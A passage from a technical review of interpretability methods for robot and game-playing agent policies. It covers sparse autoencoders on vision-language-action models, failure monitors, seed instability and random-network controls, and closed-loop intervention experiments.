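Ahmed and colleagues instead blame Swann and colleagues' decision to average the activations of all the tokens at each time step into one vector before training the autoencoder. Swann and colleagues argue that a time step, with one observation and one action, is the natural unit for a robot, and that individual image patches have little meaning. Storage was also a problem, because keeping every token's activations for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

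Averaging across tokens favours properties of the whole scene. Suppose an image input has 768 tokens, each carrying a background signal of strength 1, and the eight tokens where the gripper meets the bowl also carry a signal of strength 10. In the average, the background signal remains at 1, but the gripper signal falls to about 0.1. An autoencoder trained on such averages can therefore reduce its reconstruction error more by learning a feature for the background than by learning one for the gripper.

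Swann and colleagues tried separate tokens and found the features less interpretable, with fewer than ten general ones per layer. But they averaged the patches of each camera image, so the trial is inconclusive. *Beyond Task Success* reuses their measurements with separate autoencoders for images and actions. On one benchmark, it classes 95.5% of π0.5's features for the current image as memorised, but only 19.6% of its action features. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on which tokens go into the autoencoder.

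Grant and colleagues tested averaging tokens by replacing a policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the robot continue. π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. Averaging made almost no difference to a smaller policy, SmolVLA, and raised X-VLA's success rate from 51% to 80%. In a version of OpenVLA, averaging caused a collapse when the reconstruction overwrote the original activations, but not when they wrote it back as a residual, a correction to the activations. These experiments measure whether a policy can still act, and a reconstruction could support good actions even if all its features were memorised.

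The dispute is also narrower than it looks. Names held up for at most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary, and Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features as general. Both shares are about 0.4%. They measure different things, since MIND can name only what is on its list, but they give little support to the idea that separate tokens make most features general.

Ahmed and colleagues also used a dictionary eight times as large, a different layer, and recordings of the policy's own attempts instead of training demonstrations. Nobody has changed only the averaging. Passing MIND's test also does not rule out the kind of memorisation that Swann and colleagues describe. In two of the three LIBERO task sets that MIND used for OpenVLA, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so a feature that works only in that scene could pass even on the unseen task. The π0.5 tests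 were harder in one respect, because the researchers moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them.

### The features without names

MIND's monitor uses only named features, and most features are unnamed. The autoencoder also fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and that part has no features to name. On one set of OpenVLA tasks, the autoencoder missed 22% of the variance for new starting arrangements.

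An unlisted shortcut could easily be among the features left unnamed. A list of sensible Pong concepts would not include "odd-numbered round", so a feature that triggers one of the agent's memorised routines would probably stay unnamed. But a shortcut can also get the wrong name. If the list included the ball's height but not the enemy paddle's, a feature that tracks the paddle could be named "ball high", because the two heights nearly always match. Someone who checked only the unnamed features would then miss it.

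A study should at least count the features it leaves unnamed, or list uninterpretable features beside the named ones, as *Chessformer* does. Swann and colleagues go further and put all 2,048 features from one layer of π0.5 in an online browser, where anyone can inspect them. It would also help to distinguish features that are never active, features that nobody could interpret, and features whose names did not fit new recordings, since each calls for a different response.

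A count alone doesn't reveal how much the unnamed features matter. MIND's linear monitor offers a way to measure this, because its alarm score $s$ splits exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar{z}_j).$$

Here $z_j$ is one of the numbers the monitor records, $w_j$ is its weight, and the bars mark averages over successful episodes. If the monitor also received the unnamed features, their contributions could be listed on a separate line. Suppose the score rises by 5, of which 1.5 comes from "gripper closing next", 0.5 from "bowl grasped" and 3 from unnamed features. Leaving out the last line would make the gripper look like the main cause, although most of the rise came from unnamed features. This split would not work for every version of the monitor, since the 0.991 on π0.5 came from one based on decision trees.

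MIND already has a line of this kind for named features that are active in every ordinary frame. In one failed OpenVLA attempt, that line accounted for 32% of the evidence, compared with 30% for the decision to close the gripper. So even when the monitor uses only named features, the names can leave the largest part of an explanation unclear.

Another check is to compare the named monitor with one that uses all the activations. If the second were much more accurate, the activations not captured by the named concepts would contain useful information about failures. The two monitors tied on π0.5, which is reassuring in that respect but can't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut that closely follows a named concept would add nothing to the monitor's accuracy.

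Researchers could first inspect the unnamed features with the largest contributions. If the frames suggest a concept that isn't on the list, researchers can add it and run the naming test again. The new test would need fresh recordings, because a concept written to fit a set of frames will nearly always fit them.

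## Discovered features that are artefacts of the method

A feature can have a fitting name and still be mostly a product of the method used to find it. A different random start or a larger dictionary may produce other features from the same activations, and some methods return readable features even for a network that has learned nothing. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models, with only a few tests on agents.

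### Why data alone do not fix a vocabulary

Suppose a layer has two activations, and their values for some frame are (1, 2). If the features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), their strengths are 1 and 2. We can also rotate both directions by 53 degrees, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the strengths become 2.2 and 0.4:

$$1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=2.2\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}+0.4\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

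If the columns of $D$ are the features and $f$ holds their strengths, then $Df = (DR^\top)(Rf)$ for any rotation $R$. The rotated features, the columns of $DR^\top$, therefore give the same reconstruction as the originals on every frame, so reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between the two sets.

A sparsity penalty often favours the original features over a rotated set that reconstructs the data equally well. If most frames lie on one of the original axes, such as (1, 0), the original features need a total strength of 1, while the rotated ones need 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 (ignoring signs). But some properties, such as a robot's heading stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, have no preferred axes. If a dictionary has four features that point along both axes in both directions, their total strength averaged over all headings is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$, however far we rotate the four together.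 One training run might therefore find "north", "east", "south" and "west", and another "north-east", "south-east", "south-west" and "north-west", with nothing in the data to favour either set.

Even labels don't always determine which directions a probe learns. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe to read the board from a network that predicts Othello moves. The probe has one vector each for "empty", "mine" and "theirs". Transforming these vectors changes no prediction if another part of the probe undoes the transformation. The angle between two of the vectors was 131.3° with one seed and 104.5° with another, at the same accuracy. Cao and colleagues therefore interpreted the probe's outputs, which the transformation doesn't affect, instead of the vectors.

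Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Let $z = (z_1,\dots,z_d)$ be two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that

$$f(z) \text{ has the same distribution as } z, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j.$$

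Each new factor $f_i(z)$ mixes all the old ones, yet the new factors can generate exactly the same data. An algorithm that receives only the data therefore cannot determine which set is the original. The simplest example is two independent normal variables with equal variance, which the rotation above turns into another such pair.

The theorem does not prove that sparse methods fail, because it places no restriction on how the factors produce the data, whereas an SAE assumes that features add up linearly and that most of them are zero at any moment. The theorem makes assumptions of this kind necessary, and under strong enough conditions these ones single out one answer. (A factor that is exactly zero most of the time has no density, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.) But the theorem does imply that the choice between vocabularies comes from the assumptions. If an agent's concepts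 are not sparse, an SAE can return the wrong ones even when its reconstruction is good.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's random starting weights affect the features it learns from a language model. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and then paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same partner feature. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035.

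SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Someone who trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature, even though the second SAE had not learned it.

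Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model. They estimated, for each feature, the probability that it reappears in another run. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models differ and the dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose themselves found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The result also depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

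| How the SAE limits active features | Active features | Variance explained | Features found in at most 5% of runs | Features found in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k rule | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k rule, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

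The ordinary penalty is much more stable than the top-k rule but leaves more of the activations unexplained. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. With the top-k rule, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

Individual unstable features mattered less than stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted unstable features, reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became only slightly worse, even though they deleted four unstable features for every stable one to account for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

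Although individual features changed from run to run, the unstable features of different runs covered much the same part of the activation space. One would expect this from the heading example, where every run finds the same plane but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over far more than a single plane, covering about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

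A feature that appears in every run may still be an artefact, because all the runs share the same data and the same preference for sparsity and can produce the same error. For example, an SAE trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would tend to merge the coin with the end wall regardless of its seed.

Few comparable measurements exist for agents. Ahmed and colleagues found an overlap of over 80% between their two robot-policy autoencoders, but this covers only features that had already passed a naming test, and that test probably selects for stable features.

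### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Suppose a submarine agent's activations are (1, 0.3) when a shark is on the left and (1, −0.3) when it is on the right. An SAE with room for only one feature would learn (1, 0), which responds to any shark and leaves a squared error of 0.09. An SAE with room for two can learn each direction exactly and remove the error, still with one active feature per frame. The larger dictionary then contains "shark on the left" and "shark on the right" but no feature for sharks in general. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of concepts an agent appears to have depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

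A larger dictionary can also improve the features. When Karvonen and colleagues doubled the size of their dictionary for the board-game networks, the usual measures of SAE quality hardly changed, but the features matched the properties of the board better.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but doesn't activate in some cases where it should. Suppose "enemy nearby" has the direction (1, 0), and a shark adds (0, 1). Sharks are enemies, so a frame with a shark is represented as (1, 1). As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, the sparsity penalty is lower for a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) than for two separate ones, so training tends to rotate the shark feature to that direction. The "enemy nearby" feature is then inactive whenever the enemy is a shark.

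A feature may be active for every enemy except sharks, because sharks have a feature of their own. If a fifth of the enemies are sharks, the first feature has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%, and most people would be happy to call it "enemy nearby". They might then think the agent had missed a shark because the feature was inactive. Paulo and Belrose describe the same problem, called absorption, in language models, where a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. They doubt that absorption explains most of the differences between features learned from different random seeds, since longer training increases absorption but makes those features more similar.

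### Features in untrained networks

If a discovery method finds the same structure in a trained network and in one with random weights, training cannot have put it there. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) reports such a case with a simulated robot gripper that had to pick up an object. Some of the policy networks received camera images, while others received short codes from a separate network trained to compress 10,000 images collected by an agent acting at random.

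McInroe and colleagues mapped each network's activations and coloured the states by reward. In trained networks of both kinds, states with similar rewards were close together. But a policy network with random weights gave a similarly ordered map when it received the codes, and this held for four other ways of choosing the random weights. A random network that received raw images did not give an ordered map like this.

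The order must therefore have already been in the codes. Most of the rewards in this task reflect how close the gripper is to the object, so a good summary of the picture will also contain much of what is needed to predict the reward. Someone who saw only the trained network's map could easily have concluded that the policy had learned to track its own progress. The comparison is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because it is made by eye and each map covers three successful episodes.

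This control can be over-applied, because it tests whether training created a feature, and an agent can use features that training did not create. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose image layers kept their random starting weights, so that only the later layers learned. Two of three such Pong agents won by more than 18 points on average, out of a possible 21. If someone found a feature for the ball in the image layers of such an agent, an untrained copy would contain the same feature. The control would therefore mark it as an artefact, although the trained layers may well depend on it.

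The random image layers also affected the later layers. In Pong, agents with random image layers used between 1 and 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer, while agents with trained image layers used 58 to 64. Three agents that differed only in their random image weights used 5, 7 and 11. Norton argues that the count reflects the complexity of the game, since it rose to 19 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. That may be so, but counting features in the two kinds of Pong agent would give very different estimates of how many concepts Pong requires. In Freeway, switching off the active units of some agents made no difference to their scores, because an agent can get about 65% of the best score by pressing "up" throughout.

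### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote descriptions of the features. In the larger models, these descriptions predicted when features were active about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. Their accuracy fell to about chance only in a version where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

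A network with random weights still carries information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer, while features in the trained models became less word-specific in later layers. The descriptions were accurate, but they reflected the text more than anything the model had learned.

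By contrast, SAEs did far worse on untrained copies of the board-game networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of rare, meaningful units, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. It also matters that those networks never received the board and had to work it out from the moves. I suspect an Atari agent is often closer to the language case, because the ball and the enemies are already visible in its input. If so, the features for objects, which are the most readable, would most need comparison with an untrained agent.

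Gerasimov and colleagues found that comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can help identify artefacts. When they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred reliably across seeds, although many had accurate descriptions.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this on language models. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features.

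| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature for a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The third column supports this well, since guessing gives 0.5 and even random directions score close to the trained SAE. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because "near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random start. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to the start. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, this leaves a lot of room for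 learning. The versions with fully fixed parts do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

Their test on artificial data is harder to dispute because the true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the top-k SAE recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that the dictionary covers an agent's rare situations, which are often the ones that need explaining.

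### How many matches chance produces

A large dictionary will match some of the concepts on any list by luck. Take 2,000 features that are each active on five separate occasions, and 50 concepts that are each true 30% of the time. If a feature and a concept are unrelated, the concept is still true on all five occasions with probability $0.3^5 = 0.00243$. Among all the pairs, we should therefore expect

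$$2{,}000 \times 50 \times 0.3^5 = 243$$

matches with a precision of 100%. Most would look convincing, because every name on the list is a sensible one.

New recordings remove nearly all of the chance matches. If each feature is active on five further occasions, only about $243 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.6$ chance matches are expected to be perfect again. This calculation counts occasions rather than frames because neighbouring frames usually share the same concepts. A feature that is active for ten frames on each occasion has 50 active frames but only about five independent observations, so using $0.3^{50}$, which is practically zero, would greatly understate the probability of another perfect match by chance.

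Cao and colleagues scored dictionaries of 8,192 features against 192 properties of an Othello board, which makes 1.57 million pairs. In a comparison of that size, accepting every match with a p-value below 0.001 would produce about 1,570 matches by chance, or about eight for each property. Chance also inflates scores that keep only the best feature for each concept, because the best of 8,192 random features will look better than the best of 100.

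Cao and colleagues also measured the chance level of their main test, a detector for illegal moves. They tested whether it could tell one legal move from another, where there was nothing to detect. The AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.508 in every dictionary, close to the theoretical 0.5, so the procedure itself does not explain the best dictionary's score of about 0.75 for illegal moves.

### Using a dictionary that is not unique

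One response to instability is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable features. They also describe earlier remedies, such as tying each feature to typical activations in the data or learning features in a fixed order of importance.

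For agents, I think keeping only the stable features could remove some that are needed to explain failures. Unstable features tend to be rare, and so are many of the failures that people want to explain.

Paulo and Belrose instead treat an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, and don't claim that the list is complete or unique. This seems right when the aim is to find possible shortcuts. A feature that points to a shortcut is useful even if the next SAE misses it, provided that someone then checks it on the agent itself. If a feature has a 25% chance of appearing in any one run, the probability that it appears at least once in five runs is $1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$, so anyone looking for shortcuts should collect features from many runs.

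Instability is a much bigger problem for claims about the whole vocabulary, such as "the agent has no feature for the ball", which may be true of one dictionary but false of another.

### Controls to report

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their partly random SAEs alongside any new design, on the same data and with the same settings, and reading the gaps one measure at a time instead of declaring a pass or fail. For a study that explains an agent, the evidence above suggests a somewhat longer list:

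- How many features recur across several seeds, with the matching rule, and whether the features used in the explanation are among them.
- What happens to those features in a dictionary half or twice the size. If one splits, the explanation should probably cover all of its parts.
- The results of the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the agent. If the agent builds on a pretrained model, as many robot policies do, that model before any robot training is a useful second comparison, since the features may have come with it.
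- The scores of an SAE of the same size with random, fixed directions.
- The number of feature–concept pairs tried, how many matched, and how many of those matched again in new episodes.
- The number of matches that remain after shuffling the concept labels between episodes. Whole episodes should swap labels, because shuffling single frames would break up the bursts of activity and make chance matches look rarer than they are.

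## Testing by intervention whether the policy uses a concept

A feature can play no part in choosing the agent's actions even if it recurs across seeds, is absent from an untrained copy of the agent and has an accurate name. Suppose a feature in a robot policy becomes active whenever the gripper closes. It may help produce the movement, or it may only detect from the camera image that the fingers are moving. Recordings of the feature's activity look the same in both cases, so researchers intervene by changing its value inside the running network and checking whether the behaviour changes.

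Interventions on an agent should be tested in closed loop over a whole episode, so that the altered actions change what the agent observes next. A small error in one arm movement may disappear at the next step, or it may put the arm somewhere it never recovers from. A test on single frames can't distinguish these outcomes.

### Editing one feature

The obvious way to edit a feature is to run the activations through an SAE, change one feature's strength, and pass the decoder's output on to the next layer. But this also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so a change in behaviour could come from the missing part. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

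$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i .$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ holds the feature strengths, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The edit multiplies the strengths of the features in the set $S$ by $\alpha$, which gives $z'$. An $\alpha$ of 0 switches these features off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies them.

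For example, let $h = (3, 2)$, and let the only active feature have direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 2.5, so the SAE's reconstruction is $(2.5, 0)$. If we switched the feature off and passed on the decoder's output, the next layer would receive $(0, 0)$. The edit above instead gives $(3, 2) - 2.5\,(1, 0) = (0.5, 2)$, which leaves the second activation unchanged. It also leaves 0.5 of the first, so switching a feature off doesn't necessarily remove all the information it carried.

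The edit is larger for stronger features. Switching off a feature of strength 10 moves the activations ten times as far as switching off one of strength 1, and any large enough push may disrupt a network. Editing random features is a useful control, but a random feature may hardly ever be active, in which case the edit does almost nothing. A stricter control moves the activations by the same distance in a different direction $v$ of length 1:

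$$h'' = h - \delta v, \qquad \delta = \|h' - h\| .$$

The experimenter also needs unedited runs from the same starting positions, since most robot policies fail some of the time anyway.

### An accurate reconstruction that stops the robot

Before editing any features, Jin and colleagues checked whether two VLA policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, still worked when they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and instructions, and a smaller "action expert" that produces the movements. The table gives the average success rate over the four LIBERO task sets for some of the layers they tested.

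| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success with original activations | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completed a task. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at all eight layers tested, even where the SAE explained less of the variance. Grant and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenVLA, with no successes at any layer except the last.

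Variance explained can be misleading because it gives the most weight to the activations that vary most. Suppose one activation has a variance of 999 and another has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and replaces the second with its mean explains 99.9% of the variance. If the second activation controls when the robot closes its gripper, the robot can no longer pick anything up.

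Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies output movements. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens per action, each from 256 possible values, so a small error can change which value it picks. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy kept choosing the same tiny movements. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which seem to tolerate small errors better. This explanation is plausible, but Jin and colleagues did not test it separately.

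An SAE with this problem can still be useful, because the edit formula keeps the part the SAE missed. But any concept in that part has no feature to edit. Jin and colleagues therefore ran their OpenVLA experiments on layer 31, where the reconstruction did the least damage.

### Choosing features by events in the robot's movements

A closed-loop test requires many episodes per feature, so researchers can test only a few of the thousands in a dictionary. Jin and colleagues picked candidates using events they found without looking at the activations.

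They recorded 50 attempts at each task and reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few waypoints, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. This gave about four to seven waypoints per attempt, often where the robot reached, grasped or released something. They then grouped the waypoints within each task by camera image, hand position, gripper state and progress through the attempt. A group counted as a recurring event if it appeared in at least half of the attempts.

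The event-aligned ranking favours features whose strength changes at these events. It compares a feature's strength in the five steps before and after each waypoint with three patterns: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. After subtracting each pattern's mean and scaling it to length 1 to get $\tilde q$, the score is

$$s = \max\Big(0, \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big).$$

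With only one step on either side, the step-up pattern would be (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A feature with strengths (0, 2, 2) scores about 1.6, while one with constant strengths (5, 5, 5) scores 0. Jin and colleagues ranked features by their average score over attempts and events, and compared this with ranking them by average strength near events, ranking them by average strength over the whole task, and choosing them at random.

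They switched off the top features in each ranking one at a time, five per ranking for OpenVLA and three for π0.5. The table gives the average success rates.

| Policy and layer | No edit | Event-aligned | Strongest near events | Strongest overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
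| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The OpenVLA result is the most encouraging for the method. Switching off the event-aligned features lowered performance by 19 points, while switching off the strongest features lowered it by only about 4, even though the strongest features should receive the largest edits. In the action expert, switching off almost any strong feature ruined the policy, so the result is weak evidence of what the individual features represent.

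Jin and colleagues also ran the stricter control on 20 tasks, with newly trained SAEs and a milder edit ($\alpha = 0.6$). In OpenVLA, neither the selected features nor any other direction had a clear effect. The earlier drop came from switching features off completely, so the two results are compatible, but the OpenVLA result has no size-matched control supporting it. In the action expert, editing the selected features lowered success from 99% to 77%, compared with 79.5% for directions from principal component analysis and 89% for random directions. The SAE features were therefore hardly more disruptive than the directions from principal component analysis, a much simpler method.

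The features were also less specific than the term "event-aligned" implies. Jin and colleagues chose a feature for an event in one task, and suppressing it in a different task reduced success about as much as suppressing it in the original. For OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. For the action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. These features probably contribute to skills that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. A language model labeled the OpenVLA events, but an event's label doesn't establish the meaning of a feature that responds to it.

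The designer's choices affect the method through the waypoints. An object may slip from the gripper without changing the hand's path, and the method then detects no event and doesn't search for a feature there.

### Steering and replaying robot policies

Other researchers have edited individual neurons, which requires no SAE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose output vectors are closest to words such as "fast" or "slow". They then held groups of these neurons at a fixed value while the robot ran. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" groups held than with the "slow" groups held. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one comparison the effect was absent or slightly reversed.

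Jin and colleagues tried the method on a real robot arm running π0.5, with the words "red" and "yellow" and the instruction "Approach the chips". The arm did not consistently move towards chips of the chosen colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. This is not a direct replication, because they tested colour rather than speed, but it shows that a neuron's association with a word may not give control over the corresponding behaviour.

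Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then used them to replace its activations wholesale in a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to positions in the workspace rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup" that the policy could apply to the new scene.

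The percentage overstates how strongly the experiment supports this. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, at every position that produces a movement and at every time step. Hardly any of the network is left after that to process the new scene, so a replay is roughly what one would expect whatever the earlier layers represent. On SmolVLA, where the two parts of the policy are more interleaved, the rate was only 52.1%.

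### Features that predict failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for OpenVLA features that give early warning of failure. They recorded 500 attempts at ten long tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They trained an SAE on the first layer's activations for the camera image.

A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. To find when recovery was no longer likely, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue from each one several times. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state from which the estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less. Before that point, a predictor using the SAE features distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the original activations, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. At one alarm threshold, the SAE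 predictor caught 55% of failures in time and raised false alarms in 25% of successful attempts.

Feature 480 was among the best individual predictors. Of the 30 attempts in which it became strongest, 29 failed. The recordings show the robot nearly motionless beside the object it should pick up.

The feature may help cause the stall, or it may only respond to the arm having stopped. Rogers and colleagues made no interventions, and they describe their explanations as candidates. Some features may just indicate a hard task. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature for moka pots would predict failure well without helping to cause it.

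Using the saved simulator states, one could restart the robot from the same state before the point of no return, with and without feature 480, and compare the success rates with those for an equally large edit in another direction. If some attempts that would otherwise fail succeeded when the feature was suppressed, the feature would be helping to cause those failures.

### The maze agent's cheese

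In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what one of these agents did when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner.

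Researchers inspected one layer of a maze-solving agent and found 11 of 128 channels that seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The second condition is a good control because both edits insert activations that the network itself produced, and they differ mainly in the position of the cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

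Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by raising one of 32,768 activations, at the spot where they wanted it to go. They measured how readily the agent followed the path to each square by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along it. The measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of detecting it.

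The agent therefore has a concept of cheese that affects its moves, although it often ignores the cheese. The distance to the cheese helped predict what the agent would do. Whether the policy uses the concept may depend on where the agent is in the maze.

### What an edit can miss

The extra cheese detectors are an example of a backup pathway. Suppose a network moves its paddle if either of two features detects the ball. Switching off one feature changes nothing because the other still works, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal their role, but testing every pair in a dictionary of 2,048 features would take about 2.1 million experiments. Hilton and colleagues ran into the same problem when their edits only partly blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws.

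π0.5's backbone may have many such backups. Removing single features hardly affected it, but when Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features from its first layer at once, success on one set of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8%. That was also a much larger edit, so without a size-matched control it isn't clear how much of the drop came from losing backups.

Edits can also produce activations that never occur naturally. MIND, for example, clamped features at 1.5 times their largest recorded strength. Any damage from such an edit shows how the network responds to unnatural activations, which may have little to do with the feature's normal role.

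In a closed loop, even a modest edit can gradually lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. Jin and colleagues tested this with features in the action expert, starting from positions where the unedited policy always succeeded. Switching off the selected feature for the last 30 steps reduced success to 71%. Switching it off for 30 earlier steps, when it was more active, reduced success to 58%, and switching it off throughout the attempt reduced it to 17%. Part of the damage from a permanent edit may therefore come from the robot continuing from positions it rarely reaches without the edit.

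Success rates also miss changes in how the agent does a task. In OpenVLA, switching off event-aligned features moved the hand an average of 4.5 cm from its usual path even in attempts that succeeded, compared with 1.8 cm for random features. *Beyond Task Success* reports that π0.5 and VLA-JEPA had nearly equal success rates, but π0.5 displaced the wrong objects about seven times as far.

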